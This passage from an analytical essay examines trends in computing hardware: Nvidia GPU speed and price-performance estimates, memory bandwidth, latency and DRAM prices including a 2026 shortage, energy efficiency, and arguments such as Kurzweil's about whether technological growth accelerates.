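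Dally gives a similar breakdown for a longer period. Between 2012 and 2024, the speed at which a single Nvidia chip can run neural networks rose about 5,000-fold. Dally attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, 3 to better manufacturing, and 2 each to sparsity and die size. On a logarithmic scale, number formats account for about 40% of the gain and manufacturing for 13%.

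The factor of 3 probably understates how much manufacturing mattered. By Peddie's figures, transistor counts on Nvidia's chips have doubled about every 2.2 years, or grown more than 40-fold over 12 years. Tensor cores use many transistors, and a 2012 chip could have held far fewer of them, so much of the gain that Dally credits to better instructions also needed denser chips.

Huang's figure describes a real benefit for some users. A company that ran its models in FP16 on a P100 and now runs them in FP4 gets the full speed-up from shorter numbers, and according to The Next Platform the change does little harm to language models. Training is more sensitive to rounding. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that developers often trained at higher precision, although Nvidia now lists an FP4 speed for training on Rubin. The factor of 2 for sparsity is harder to defend because it applies only to networks with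 the right pattern of zeros.

Huang's law is much weaker as a forecast. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Each halving usually doubles arithmetic speed, so these two could provide at most another factor of four, even if neural networks could work with single-bit numbers.

### The MIT study of 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT, fitted a separate trend for each number format to 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. These are their results without sparsity:

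| Quantity | All models: growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Top model of each year: growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 69% | 1.3 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 | 58% | 1.5 |
| FP64 speed, chips with many 64-bit cores | 40% | 2.05 | 41% | 2.0 |
| FP64 speed, chips with few 64-bit cores | 20% | 3.8 | | |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 | 23% | 3.4 |
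| Power rating | 5% | 15 | 9% | 8.5 |

With sparsity, the doubling times for all models fall to 1.27 years in FP16 and 1.46 in FP32.

The study uses tensor-core speeds wherever a chip has them, so the arrival of tensor cores in 2017 for FP16 and 2020 for FP32 counts as growth. Each series also mixes number formats. GPUs before 2016 had no FP16 hardware and did 16-bit work at FP32 speed, so the FP16 series uses their FP32 figures. From 2020 the FP32 series uses TF32, which has only 19 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for mixing formats, but the effect is much smaller here. The switch from 32 to 16 bits accounts for about one of the more than 12 doublings that the FP16 trend implies over 18 years.

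FP64 speed has grown more slowly, and among the top models it has fallen since the H100 of 2022. The B300 has so few 64-bit cores that the study leaves it out of the FP64 series for top models. Nvidia chose this design and was not forced into it by a technical limit, since AMD's best GPU of the same year is 63 times as fast as the B300 in FP64 and slightly faster in FP16. AI has little use for 64-bit numbers, so Nvidia gave most of the space for 64-bit cores to other circuits. Its Rubin GPU can still do 33 trillion FP64 operations per second, a quarter of its ordinary FP32 speed.

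The power ratings of the top GPUs have risen far above those of the rest. The best GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Most others stayed between 200 and 300 watts, because a standard expansion card can receive only about 300.

### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI finds that FP16 speed grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, compared with growth of 62% a year in the MIT study. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of chips. Epoch AI's dataset covers more than 180 AI processors from many companies. An ordinary regression gives each model the same weight, so a chip that hardly anyone bought counts as much as the H100.

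Epoch AI also puts tensor cores on a separate trend line. Comparing two chips shows how much this matters. The P100 of April 2016 can do 21 trillion FP16 operations per second in its fastest version. The H100 of September 2022 can do 130 trillion with its ordinary cores and 990 trillion with its tensor cores. Between the two chips, speed doubled every 2.5 years if only ordinary cores are counted, and every 1.2 years if tensor cores are included.

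Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a combined series because tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for space on the same chip. That seems right for measuring past progress, since AI developers did switch to tensor cores and got the extra speed. For judging how fast chips are improving now, the combined series is too optimistic because it includes the jump in 2017. On tensor cores alone, Nvidia's best FP16 speed went from 125 trillion in mid-2017 to 2,500 trillion in August 2025, a doubling every 1.9 years even with the second die. (Epoch AI's separation is incomplete, too. Its ordinary FP16 series lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations per second, which is the speed of its tensor cores.)

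The longest doubling times come from Epoch AI's 2022 analysis, which did not count tensor cores. It gives 2.3 years for FP32 speed across 470 GPUs, 2.7 years for the top GPUs and 2.9 years for FP16. The FP16 estimate is based on only 91 GPUs and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.8 years, so the estimate is weak evidence that FP16 speed grew more slowly than FP32 speed.

### Performance per dollar

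Higher prices cancel part of the gain in speed. The Next Platform puts the launch price of a P100 at around $5,000 and expected a Blackwell GPU to cost $35,000 to $40,000, about 7.5 times as much. Dividing the 132-fold gain in FP16 speed without sparsity by 7.5 leaves an 18-fold gain per dollar, or a doubling every 1.9 years. This comparison includes the second die because the buyer pays for it. The MIT regression gives a similar result for all models. FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling every 2.0 years, and FP32 speed per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years.

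Estimates agree better on performance per dollar than on speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues give Epoch AI's figure as 30% a year for both formats. They contrast their work with that of the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of GPU arithmetic fell by about 24% a year across many types of GPU. But a 24% fall in price means that a dollar buys 32% more arithmetic, which is almost exactly the MIT result for FP32.

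Epoch AI's 2022 analysis found that GPUs' FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 2.7. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. For GPUs that AI researchers used, the doubling time was somewhat shorter, at 2.1 years, but Epoch AI suspected this was partly because researchers had started buying better models. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it leaves out the tensor cores and short number formats that AI developers have since adopted.

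In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so an FP4 operation counts for a quarter of an FP16 one. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

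That growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most spending was on the H100 and the similar H200, whose price hardly changed. Sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, also lowered the average, because it offers only a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The share of spending on Blackwell GPUs then rose from a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to about four fifths a year later, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

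By the end of 2025 the switch was nearly complete, and Epoch AI's figures imply a rise of only 2% or 3% in the last quarter. Three years is a short period for a series that moves in steps. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives growth of 40% a year instead of 49%.

Some of the recent gain also depends on FP4. The GB300, which uses the newer version of Blackwell, offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200 on Epoch AI's measure. But Epoch AI lists the same FP16 speed for both, so a buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic gets no extra speed.

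Prices are the weakest part of all these estimates. Nvidia typically publishes no official price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips. It counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which excludes a seller's usual profit. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. If more spending moved to Google's chips, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

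Listed speeds are also optimistic because they assume a boost clock that a GPU can sustain only briefly before it overheats and slows down. According to Epoch AI's 2023 report, training reaches between 20% and 70% of peak speed, depending on the model and how developers divide it among chips. Going from 20% to 70% raises the achieved speed by a factor of 3.5, almost two doublings, on the same hardware.

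Rubin will probably cause the next jump in performance per dollar. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia sold $20 billion worth of Rubin in the first quarter of sales, and that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing strategy. Rubin would have to cost 3.5 times as much as Blackwell to cancel the gain in speed for FP4 work, or 1.8 times as much for FP16 work.

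## Memory, data transfer and energy efficiency

A processor needs a steady supply of data from memory, but memory speed has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled every 1.4 years, while the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory has doubled every 3.4 years. If a job depends on both, its speed improves at a rate somewhere between the two, and that rate changes over time.

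A memory's capacity is how many bytes it holds. Its bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can deliver, and its latency is the delay before the first requested data arrives. Latency matters most for small requests and bandwidth for large ones. A memory module from 2000 had a latency of 52 nanoseconds and a bandwidth of 1.6 gigabytes per second. Fetching 8 bytes took 57 nanoseconds, almost all of it latency. Fetching a megabyte took 625 microseconds, of which less than a ten-thousandth was latency.

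### Why latency lags behind bandwidth

Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared old and new products in four technologies. For a processor, bandwidth here means instructions per second, and latency means the time one simple operation takes. The last column follows from Patterson's annual rates:

| Technology | Period | Bandwidth gain | Latency gain | Years for bandwidth to double | Years for latency to halve |
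| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | 1982–2001 | 2,250× | 21× | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Local network | 1978–2003 | 1,000× | 16× | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Disk | 1983–2003 | 143× | 8× | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Memory (DRAM) | 1980–2000 | 120× | 4× | 2.9 | 10 |

In the time that bandwidth doubled, latency improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. Patterson's rule of thumb is that bandwidth grows by at least the square of the improvement in latency. In memory and disks, capacity grew faster than either. A DRAM chip held 4,000 times as many bits in 2000 as in 1980, a doubling every 1.7 years.

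Engineers can raise bandwidth by moving more bits at once. Between 1980 and 2000 the data path of a memory module widened from 16 bits to 64, so each transfer carried four times as much data. A wider path doesn't shorten the wait for the first bit, which still has to travel from its cell to the processor. DRAM cells sit in a grid, and to read one, the chip selects its row by sending a signal along one long wire, then senses the cell's charge through another. These wires account for most of the delay. Smaller cells would have shortened the wires, but manufacturers used the space to fit more cells, and the chips grew from 35 to 204 square millimetres.

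Improvements in latency usually help bandwidth too, but the reverse is rarely true. When disks went from 3,600 to 15,000 rotations per minute, the wait for data to come round under the head fell by a factor of 4.2, and data also passed the head faster. Packing 56 times as many bits into each inch of track raised bandwidth further but did not shorten the wait. Some methods of raising bandwidth, such as holding requests in a queue so that the memory is never idle, make latency worse. Patterson also blames marketing for the slower improvement in latency, because buyers understand a bigger number of bytes per second more easily than a smaller number of nanoseconds.

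DRAM latency has improved even more slowly since then. *Tiered-Latency DRAM* (2018) reports that over 11 years the cost of a bit fell 16-fold, while two standard measures of latency fell by 31% and 26%. Those declines in latency average about 3% a year, less than half of Patterson's 7%. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) surveys datasheets published between 1970 and 2021 for 58 DRAM chips from 19 manufacturers. It finds no significant improvement in any of four key timings over the last two decades.

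Processor speeds rose faster than memory delays fell, so each delay took up more clock cycles. In Patterson's comparison, a 225-nanosecond delay in the early 1980s lasted about three clock cycles on a 12.5 MHz processor. By 2001, a 52-nanosecond delay lasted 78 cycles on a 1.5 GHz processor. Designers responded with caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor chip that hold recently used data. In one Intel processor that Patterson describes, caches took up about 85% of the 211 million transistors. GPUs mostly avoid the problem by switching to other work while they wait for data, so capacity and bandwidth usually matter more than latency for them.

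### The price of DRAM since 1957

The longest price series for memory comes from John McCallum, a retired computer science professor. It begins in 1957, before DRAM existed, so the earliest entries are for older kinds of memory. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that the price in this series fell by 36% a year up to 2018, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the amount of memory a dollar bought doubled every 1.5 years and grew tenfold every five. In a second series, which covers 1991 to 2019, the price fell by 33% a year, and the amount a dollar bought doubled every 1.7 years.

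From 2010 onwards the decline was only 15% a year in McCallum's data and 12% in the other series. The doubling time therefore rose to between 4.3 and 5.4 years. (McCallum's prices are the cheapest on sale to ordinary buyers, not averages, according to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that extends the series to 2026.)

Other figures make the slowdown look more severe. I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018) reports that the price of a bit fell by 33% a year from 1978 to 2012 and by only 3% a year from 2012 to 2017. But the price jumped 47% in 2017, the largest annual rise since 1978. From 2012 to 2016, it fell by about 13% a year, which matches AI Impacts' figures.

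Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Memory*, go further and describe the cost of a byte as flat for over a decade. With prices this volatile, the choice of dates can make a slow decline look flat, so "flat" is probably a little too strong for the 2010s. All of these sources agree that memory prices no longer fall at their old rate.

The main technical reason is the capacitor that holds each bit. It must store enough charge for the chip to detect through a long wire, even after some of the charge leaks away between refreshes. At a given voltage, the charge is proportional to the area of the capacitor's plates. Manufacturers build the capacitor as a tall, narrow cylinder to get enough area from a tiny patch of silicon.

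Halving the cylinder's width lets four times as many fit on the chip. The area of the wall is π × width × height, so keeping the same area requires twice the height, which makes the cylinder four times as tall relative to its width. Etching such deep, narrow holes is expensive, and Dayo and colleagues identify this cost, together with the complex transistors needed to limit leakage, as the main constraint. Newer manufacturing processes still make DRAM cells smaller, but each cell costs as much as before.

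Growth in chip capacity has slowed too. *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020) puts the increase from 1999 to 2017 at about 128-fold, a doubling every 2.6 years instead of Patterson's 1.7. Flash makers got around a similar limit by stacking cells in layers. DRAM makers are working on the same idea, but nobody yet knows what stacked DRAM cells would cost. Dayo and colleagues report that the fast memory inside processor chips, which uses transistors instead of capacitors, has also stopped getting cheaper per byte, because small manufacturing differences matter more as its transistors shrink.

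### GPU memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured memory on the same 102 Nvidia GPUs as arithmetic speed:

| Quantity | All models: growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Top model of each year: growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Size per dollar | 9% | 8.0 | 6% | 12 |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 | 6% | 13 |

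For GPUs with only graphics memory, the cheaper of the two types in the study, memory size per dollar grew 11% a year and bandwidth per dollar grew 5%. The study does not adjust prices for inflation, so the real rates are a few points higher. Even so, buyers have got more memory mostly by paying more for each GPU.

The more expensive type is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have used since 2016. A stack of HBM contains 8 or 12 DRAM chips on top of a control chip, with vertical wires running through them. The stack sits beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that a stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, far too many for an ordinary circuit board.

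Based on the figures in Dayo and colleagues, a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers about 1.2 terabytes per second, roughly 27 times as much as a standard module of DDR5, the current type of main memory. The stack's DRAM cells are no faster, but it has 1,024 data connections to the module's 64, which accounts for a factor of 16, and each connection runs about 1.7 times as fast.

Short connections also save energy. Moving a bit takes about 2 picojoules with HBM and 10 with memory on a circuit board. At 8 terabytes per second, the bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU, HBM needs about 128 watts for data transfer. Circuit-board memory would need 640 watts, more than half of the 1,100-watt rating of Nvidia's best 2025 GPU.

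HBM immediately raised the highest bandwidth on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second, but capacity initially fell from 32 to 16 gigabytes. Since then, HBM's capacity and bandwidth have each grown faster than those of graphics memory, by about 14 percentage points a year.

That trend has its own limits. Stacks can sit along only two edges of the processor, because the other two carry different connections. A stack also cannot easily be taller than the processor beside it, so adding layers requires thinner, more fragile chips. Each added layer makes a defect in the stack more likely. If 99% of layers attach correctly, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 89% of twelve-layer ones.

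Because memory size and bandwidth have grown together, the time a GPU needs to read its whole memory has barely changed, from 22 milliseconds for the P100 of 2016 to about 27 for the H100 and 24 for Blackwell. This matters for language models because the GPU reads all the model's weights, along with a record of the conversation so far, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If the weights fill an H100's 80 gigabytes, one user can get at most about 37 tokens per second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Operators can produce more tokens from the same hardware by serving many users at once, since one read of the weights then produces a token for each user. But each conversation needs its own record, which also takes up memory and bandwidth. Patel and colleagues conclude that bandwidth, not arithmetic, limits most of this work.

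The imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown unevenly. In 16-bit arithmetic, the P100 could do about 29 operations for every byte it read from memory. The H100 can do about 330, mainly because of tensor cores, and the B200 about 275. The B200 is much faster in 4-bit arithmetic, but each byte then holds two numbers instead of half of one, so it does about as many operations per number read as the H100 does in 16-bit. Shorter formats therefore help with bandwidth as well as arithmetic, for as long as developers can keep shortening them.

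### A job with two rates of improvement

Suppose a job spends half its time on arithmetic and half on moving data, and cannot do both at once. The top GPU's arithmetic speed grows by 69% a year and its bandwidth by 30%, so over eight years they improve 66-fold and 8-fold. The new running time, as a fraction of the old one, is

0.5/66 + 0.5/8 = 0.0076 + 0.0625 = 0.070

The job runs 14 times as fast, which is a doubling every 2.1 years. Arithmetic alone doubled every 1.3 years and bandwidth every 2.7.

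After those eight years, moving data takes up 89% of the running time. If both trends continue for another eight years, the job becomes only 8.8 times faster, which is a doubling every 2.5 years. The job's rate of improvement therefore slows even though neither part's trend has changed, and it eventually settles at the rate for data movement. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would have raised the gain over the first eight years only from 14-fold to 16-fold.

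Even a small delay that never shrinks substantially limits how much faster a job can get. If constant latency accounted for 5% of the original running time, and arithmetic and data transfer each took half of the rest, the job would run only 8.6 times faster after the first eight years.

Many programs can calculate and move data at the same time, so their running time is that of the slower part. In the example, this overlap makes the job faster at both dates but lowers the gain to 8-fold, because bandwidth determines the running time in both cases.

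Developers also change what they run over eight years. They rearrange programs to do more arithmetic on each number they fetch, because arithmetic capacity grows faster than data transfer. But they also build larger models whenever memory grows, which Patel and colleagues compare to Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the available time. Measuring a fixed job is the right way to compare hardware, but it can miss much of what users gain.

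### HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip

Chip designers have addressed the bandwidth shortage partly by adding more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that, for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component costs in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The latest share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost were at the edge of its plausible range. Processor dies account for about 13% of component costs.

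These are shares of component costs, not of the price customers pay, which also includes the designer's profit. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

The total supply of memory bandwidth has grown far faster than the bandwidth of each chip. Epoch AI calculates that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second and is growing 4.1-fold a year, doubling every six months. The bandwidth of the best single GPU grows about 30% a year. Most of the growth in total bandwidth must therefore come from buying more chips, so it requires more memory factories as well as better memory.

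### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers could not expand fast enough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the HBM bottleneck to 2025, when US companies rapidly increased production of chips with large memories. HBM also shares production lines with ordinary DRAM and needs more silicon per bit. In one comparison by Patel and colleagues, an ordinary DRAM chip held 85% more bits per square millimetre than an HBM chip, which loses space to the vertical wires. Switching a production line from that DRAM chip to HBM would cut its output of bits by almost half.

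Contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers, rose by 45% to 50% for ordinary DRAM in the last quarter of 2025. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports this figure from the market research firm TrendForce, which forecast a further rise of 90% to 95% for the following quarter. TrendForce had originally forecast a rise of 8% to 13% for the last quarter of 2025, and in late October it raised this only to 18% to 23%, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025).

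By August 2026 a standard one-gigabyte chip of DDR4, the previous type of main memory, cost $25. Notebookcheck reports that this was a record and 8.6 times the price in June 2016. If the price had instead fallen by 12% a year since 2016, the chip would have cost about 80 cents, or 5 cents at the old rate of 33% a year. DDR4 may exaggerate the rise in memory prices, because manufacturers are moving production to newer types, but DDR5 prices also rose sharply. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a popular DDR5 kit that had once fallen to $100 and cost $599.99 in August. TechSpot reports an analysis by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that puts memory prices back at their 2007 level.

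Ordinary memory has caught up with HBM in price. In mid-2025, HBM cost more than four times as much as DDR5. TrendForce expects the newest HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The DDR4 chip already costs $25.

Large cloud companies are paying these prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending rises by 50%. Those figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That seems unlikely while these companies are expanding, so the 68% may be too high, but it gives an idea of how much high memory prices could reduce the computing power they buy.

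The shortage will probably last through 2027. Three companies make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and a new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to build, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects price rises to slow during 2027, to between 0% and 5% a quarter in the second half. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts still imply that prices will be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

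Sources disagree about supply in the meantime. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026) in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce's review of the third quarter of 2026, reported in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, forecasts that bit shipments will still grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources mean supply to buyers without long-term contracts, but this is a guess.

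DRAM prices are likely to fall once new factories open, and past jumps have not ended the long decline. The price rose by 45% in 1988, in the middle of a period when it fell by an average of 33% a year. But new factories may not end the slowdown in that decline since about 2010. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) predicts that the cost per bit will stay flat even after the shortage ends, because new factories do not make capacitors easier to shrink.

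### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the first computers, a trend known as Koomey's law. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* looks at the later data separately and reports a doubling time of 2.6 years since 2000. Efficiency improves 83-fold in a decade at the earlier rate and 14-fold at the later one.

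Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, after which chipmakers could no longer save much energy by lowering the voltage.

Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the best energy efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. Because performance grew faster than efficiency, power consumption would double about every ten years at these rates.

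AI chips have improved faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55% a year among Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs, doubling every 1.57 years. This matches Koomey's original figure by coincidence. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling every two years for leading chips from several companies. As with arithmetic speed, part of the difference probably comes from how the two studies treat the arrival of tensor cores.

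Recent gains in energy efficiency depend heavily on the number format. The H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its rated power, and the B300, released almost three years later, does about 2.3 trillion. At that pace, 16-bit efficiency doubles every 4.2 years. But if each chip uses its shortest floating-point format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for the B300, efficiency rises about 4.5-fold over the same period and doubles every 1.4 years.

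Moving data is becoming a harder energy problem than arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per watt has grown by only 19% a year among the top GPUs, doubling every 3.9 years. At 2 picojoules per bit, fetching one 16-bit number from HBM takes 32 picojoules, enough for an H100 to do about 45 arithmetic operations. A program that uses each number only once or twice therefore gains little from more efficient arithmetic.

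The energy efficiency of arithmetic will also reach a limit eventually. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving after about a 200-fold gain over the H100. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that gain would take until about 2038. The estimate assumes that chips keep turning nearly all the energy of each switch into heat.

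For now, demand is growing much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year, while the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. GPUs use only about 40% of the power in these data centres, so halving their consumption would cut the total by about a fifth, plus any savings on cooling.

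## Whether a new technology speeds up a trend

Improvement in hard disks, processor clocks and DRAM slowed as the technology behind each neared a physical limit. A new technology sometimes restores the old pace or even raises it, as people often predict, but not reliably. Magnetoresistive (MR) disk heads and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each began a long period of faster growth. Tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits in GPUs, gave one large jump, and growth then returned to roughly its earlier rate. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) has so far produced neither a large jump nor a long period of faster growth.

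### S-curves

An S-curve is a path of improvement that starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens near a limit. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual explanation. At first engineers struggle to make the technology work. Once they succeed, it attracts researchers and money and improves quickly. Improvement eventually slows because the technology reaches a limit of size or scale, or because companies start investing in something else.

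The standard equation is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the limit, t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half the limit, and k is the initial growth rate. When performance is y, the growth rate is k × (1 − y/L). A technology therefore grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of its limit, at 90% when it is at 10%, and at half when it is at 50%. Early data can give a good estimate of k but almost no information about L, because a logistic curve looks just like an exponential up to about a tenth of its limit.

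A long exponential trend could be a chain of these curves, with a new technology taking over each time an old one flattens. Suppose that each technology has a limit R times as high as the last one, and that a successor takes over every D years, always at the same stage of its own curve. Performance then rises by a factor of R every D years, so the doubling time of the whole chain is

T = D × ln 2 / ln R

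If each limit is 100 times the previous one and successors take over every 14 years, performance doubles every 2.1 years on average. If they take over every 21 years, it doubles every 3.2 years. This average does not depend on the growth rate k, because a technology that improves quickly reaches its limit sooner and then stays there longer before its successor takes over. The long-run trend speeds up only if successors arrive more often or raise the limit further.

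### Kurzweil's argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case that such chains continue and speed up. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, presents this as a general pattern in technology. For computing, the argument has three premises:

1. **Each technology saturates.** Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller until, Kurzweil says, that approach ran out.
2. **A successor arrives in time.** Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, plots 49 famous computing machines and finds that growth continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these.
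3. **The joined curve keeps its pace or speeds up.** Kurzweil thinks that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. One possible reason is feedback: engineers use each generation of computers to design and manufacture the next, as Jurvetson (2009), in *Transcending Moore's Law*, points out.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is a claim about timing that no physical law guarantees. The feedback in the third is real, but the work also gets harder. By one estimate from 2004, the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Growth speeds up only if the better tools more than make up for such costs.

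### Two centuries of computing

The longest record is in the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices with a person doing sums by hand. One unit of computing power is the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Performance has improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

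Most of that growth came after a major break in the trend around World War II. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier draft, puts the improvement in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, which is 2.3% a year or a doubling every 30 years. It also gives a gain of 1 trillion to 5 trillion times since 1900, after allowing for cost, and an average growth rate of 30% to 35% a year. If the gain before 1940 was no more than tenfold, growth after that must have been about 50% to 60% a year, a doubling roughly every year and a half, so the century's average is too high for the earlier period and too low for the later one.

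This record gives Kurzweil's second premise some support, because growth continued as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and microprocessors replaced separate transistors. The earlier history supports it less. The oldest surviving mechanical calculator dates from 1642, and Nordhaus estimates that people had built fewer than 100 working ones by 1800. Calculators did not sell in large numbers until the 1890s, and a Burroughs test of 1909 found that a clerk with a calculator was only six times as fast as a clerk without one. Mechanical calculation went on for about three centuries before electronics made rapid growth possible.

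The date of the break is also awkward for Jurvetson, who writes that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. (Nordhaus switches from addition speed to broader measures of performance at about the same date. That could create an artificial jump, but it would not by itself produce sixty years of faster growth.)

### Faster than exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth had been exponential. They used six series from a database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. The series cover data stored per unit of volume, data sent per second and calculations per second, and the same three per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Each series includes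 only products that set a new record.

The test uses a curve with one extra parameter, λ:

ln y = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary exponential trend ln y = α + βt. For other values of λ, the doubling time changes by λ × ln 2 each year, so a λ of −0.05 shortens it by 3.5 years per century. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ in all six series and rejected a constant growth rate at statistically significant levels.

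If the doubling time keeps shrinking like this, it eventually reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. That is physically impossible, so the trend has to break first. The data are too uncertain to give a useful estimate of when the doubling time would reach zero, let alone when the trend will break.

Other curves fit just as well. Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a breakpoint, and a double exponential, the form Kurzweil proposed. They scored each curve on how well it fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the curve with a shrinking doubling time in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than it in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best.

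These results establish that information technology improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but not that it kept speeding up, which Kurzweil's argument requires. A single change of pace, like the one Nordhaus found, fits about equally well. Under continuous acceleration, the next doubling should take less time than the last, but a single change gives no reason to expect that. Nagy and colleagues also observe that anyone who allows two trends has no basis for ruling out a third.

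Several trends have since slowed, including growth in computations per joule after 2000 and growth in DRAM per dollar after 2010. The database is too old to cover most of this.

### Choosing the successors afterwards

Both kinds of evidence depend on knowing which technologies won. Kurzweil plotted famous machines, and Koh and Magee's series keep only the record holders. This leaves out technologies that people expected to take over but that never did, such as the charge-coupled memory chips that Moore was counting on in 1975. Once we know the winners, it is easy to give each one an S-curve and find that the next began in time. Even the number of curves is a choice. Kurzweil divides the history of computing machines into five technologies, while Nordhaus's list has seven stages, including calculation by hand. Jurvetson acknowledges the problem, warning that "one can tell any choice of stories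 from the selection of segments".

This objection weakens the inference that another successor will come, because a trend that ended for lack of a successor would not be a famous example of exponential growth. The past growth was still real, however one divides the joined curve.

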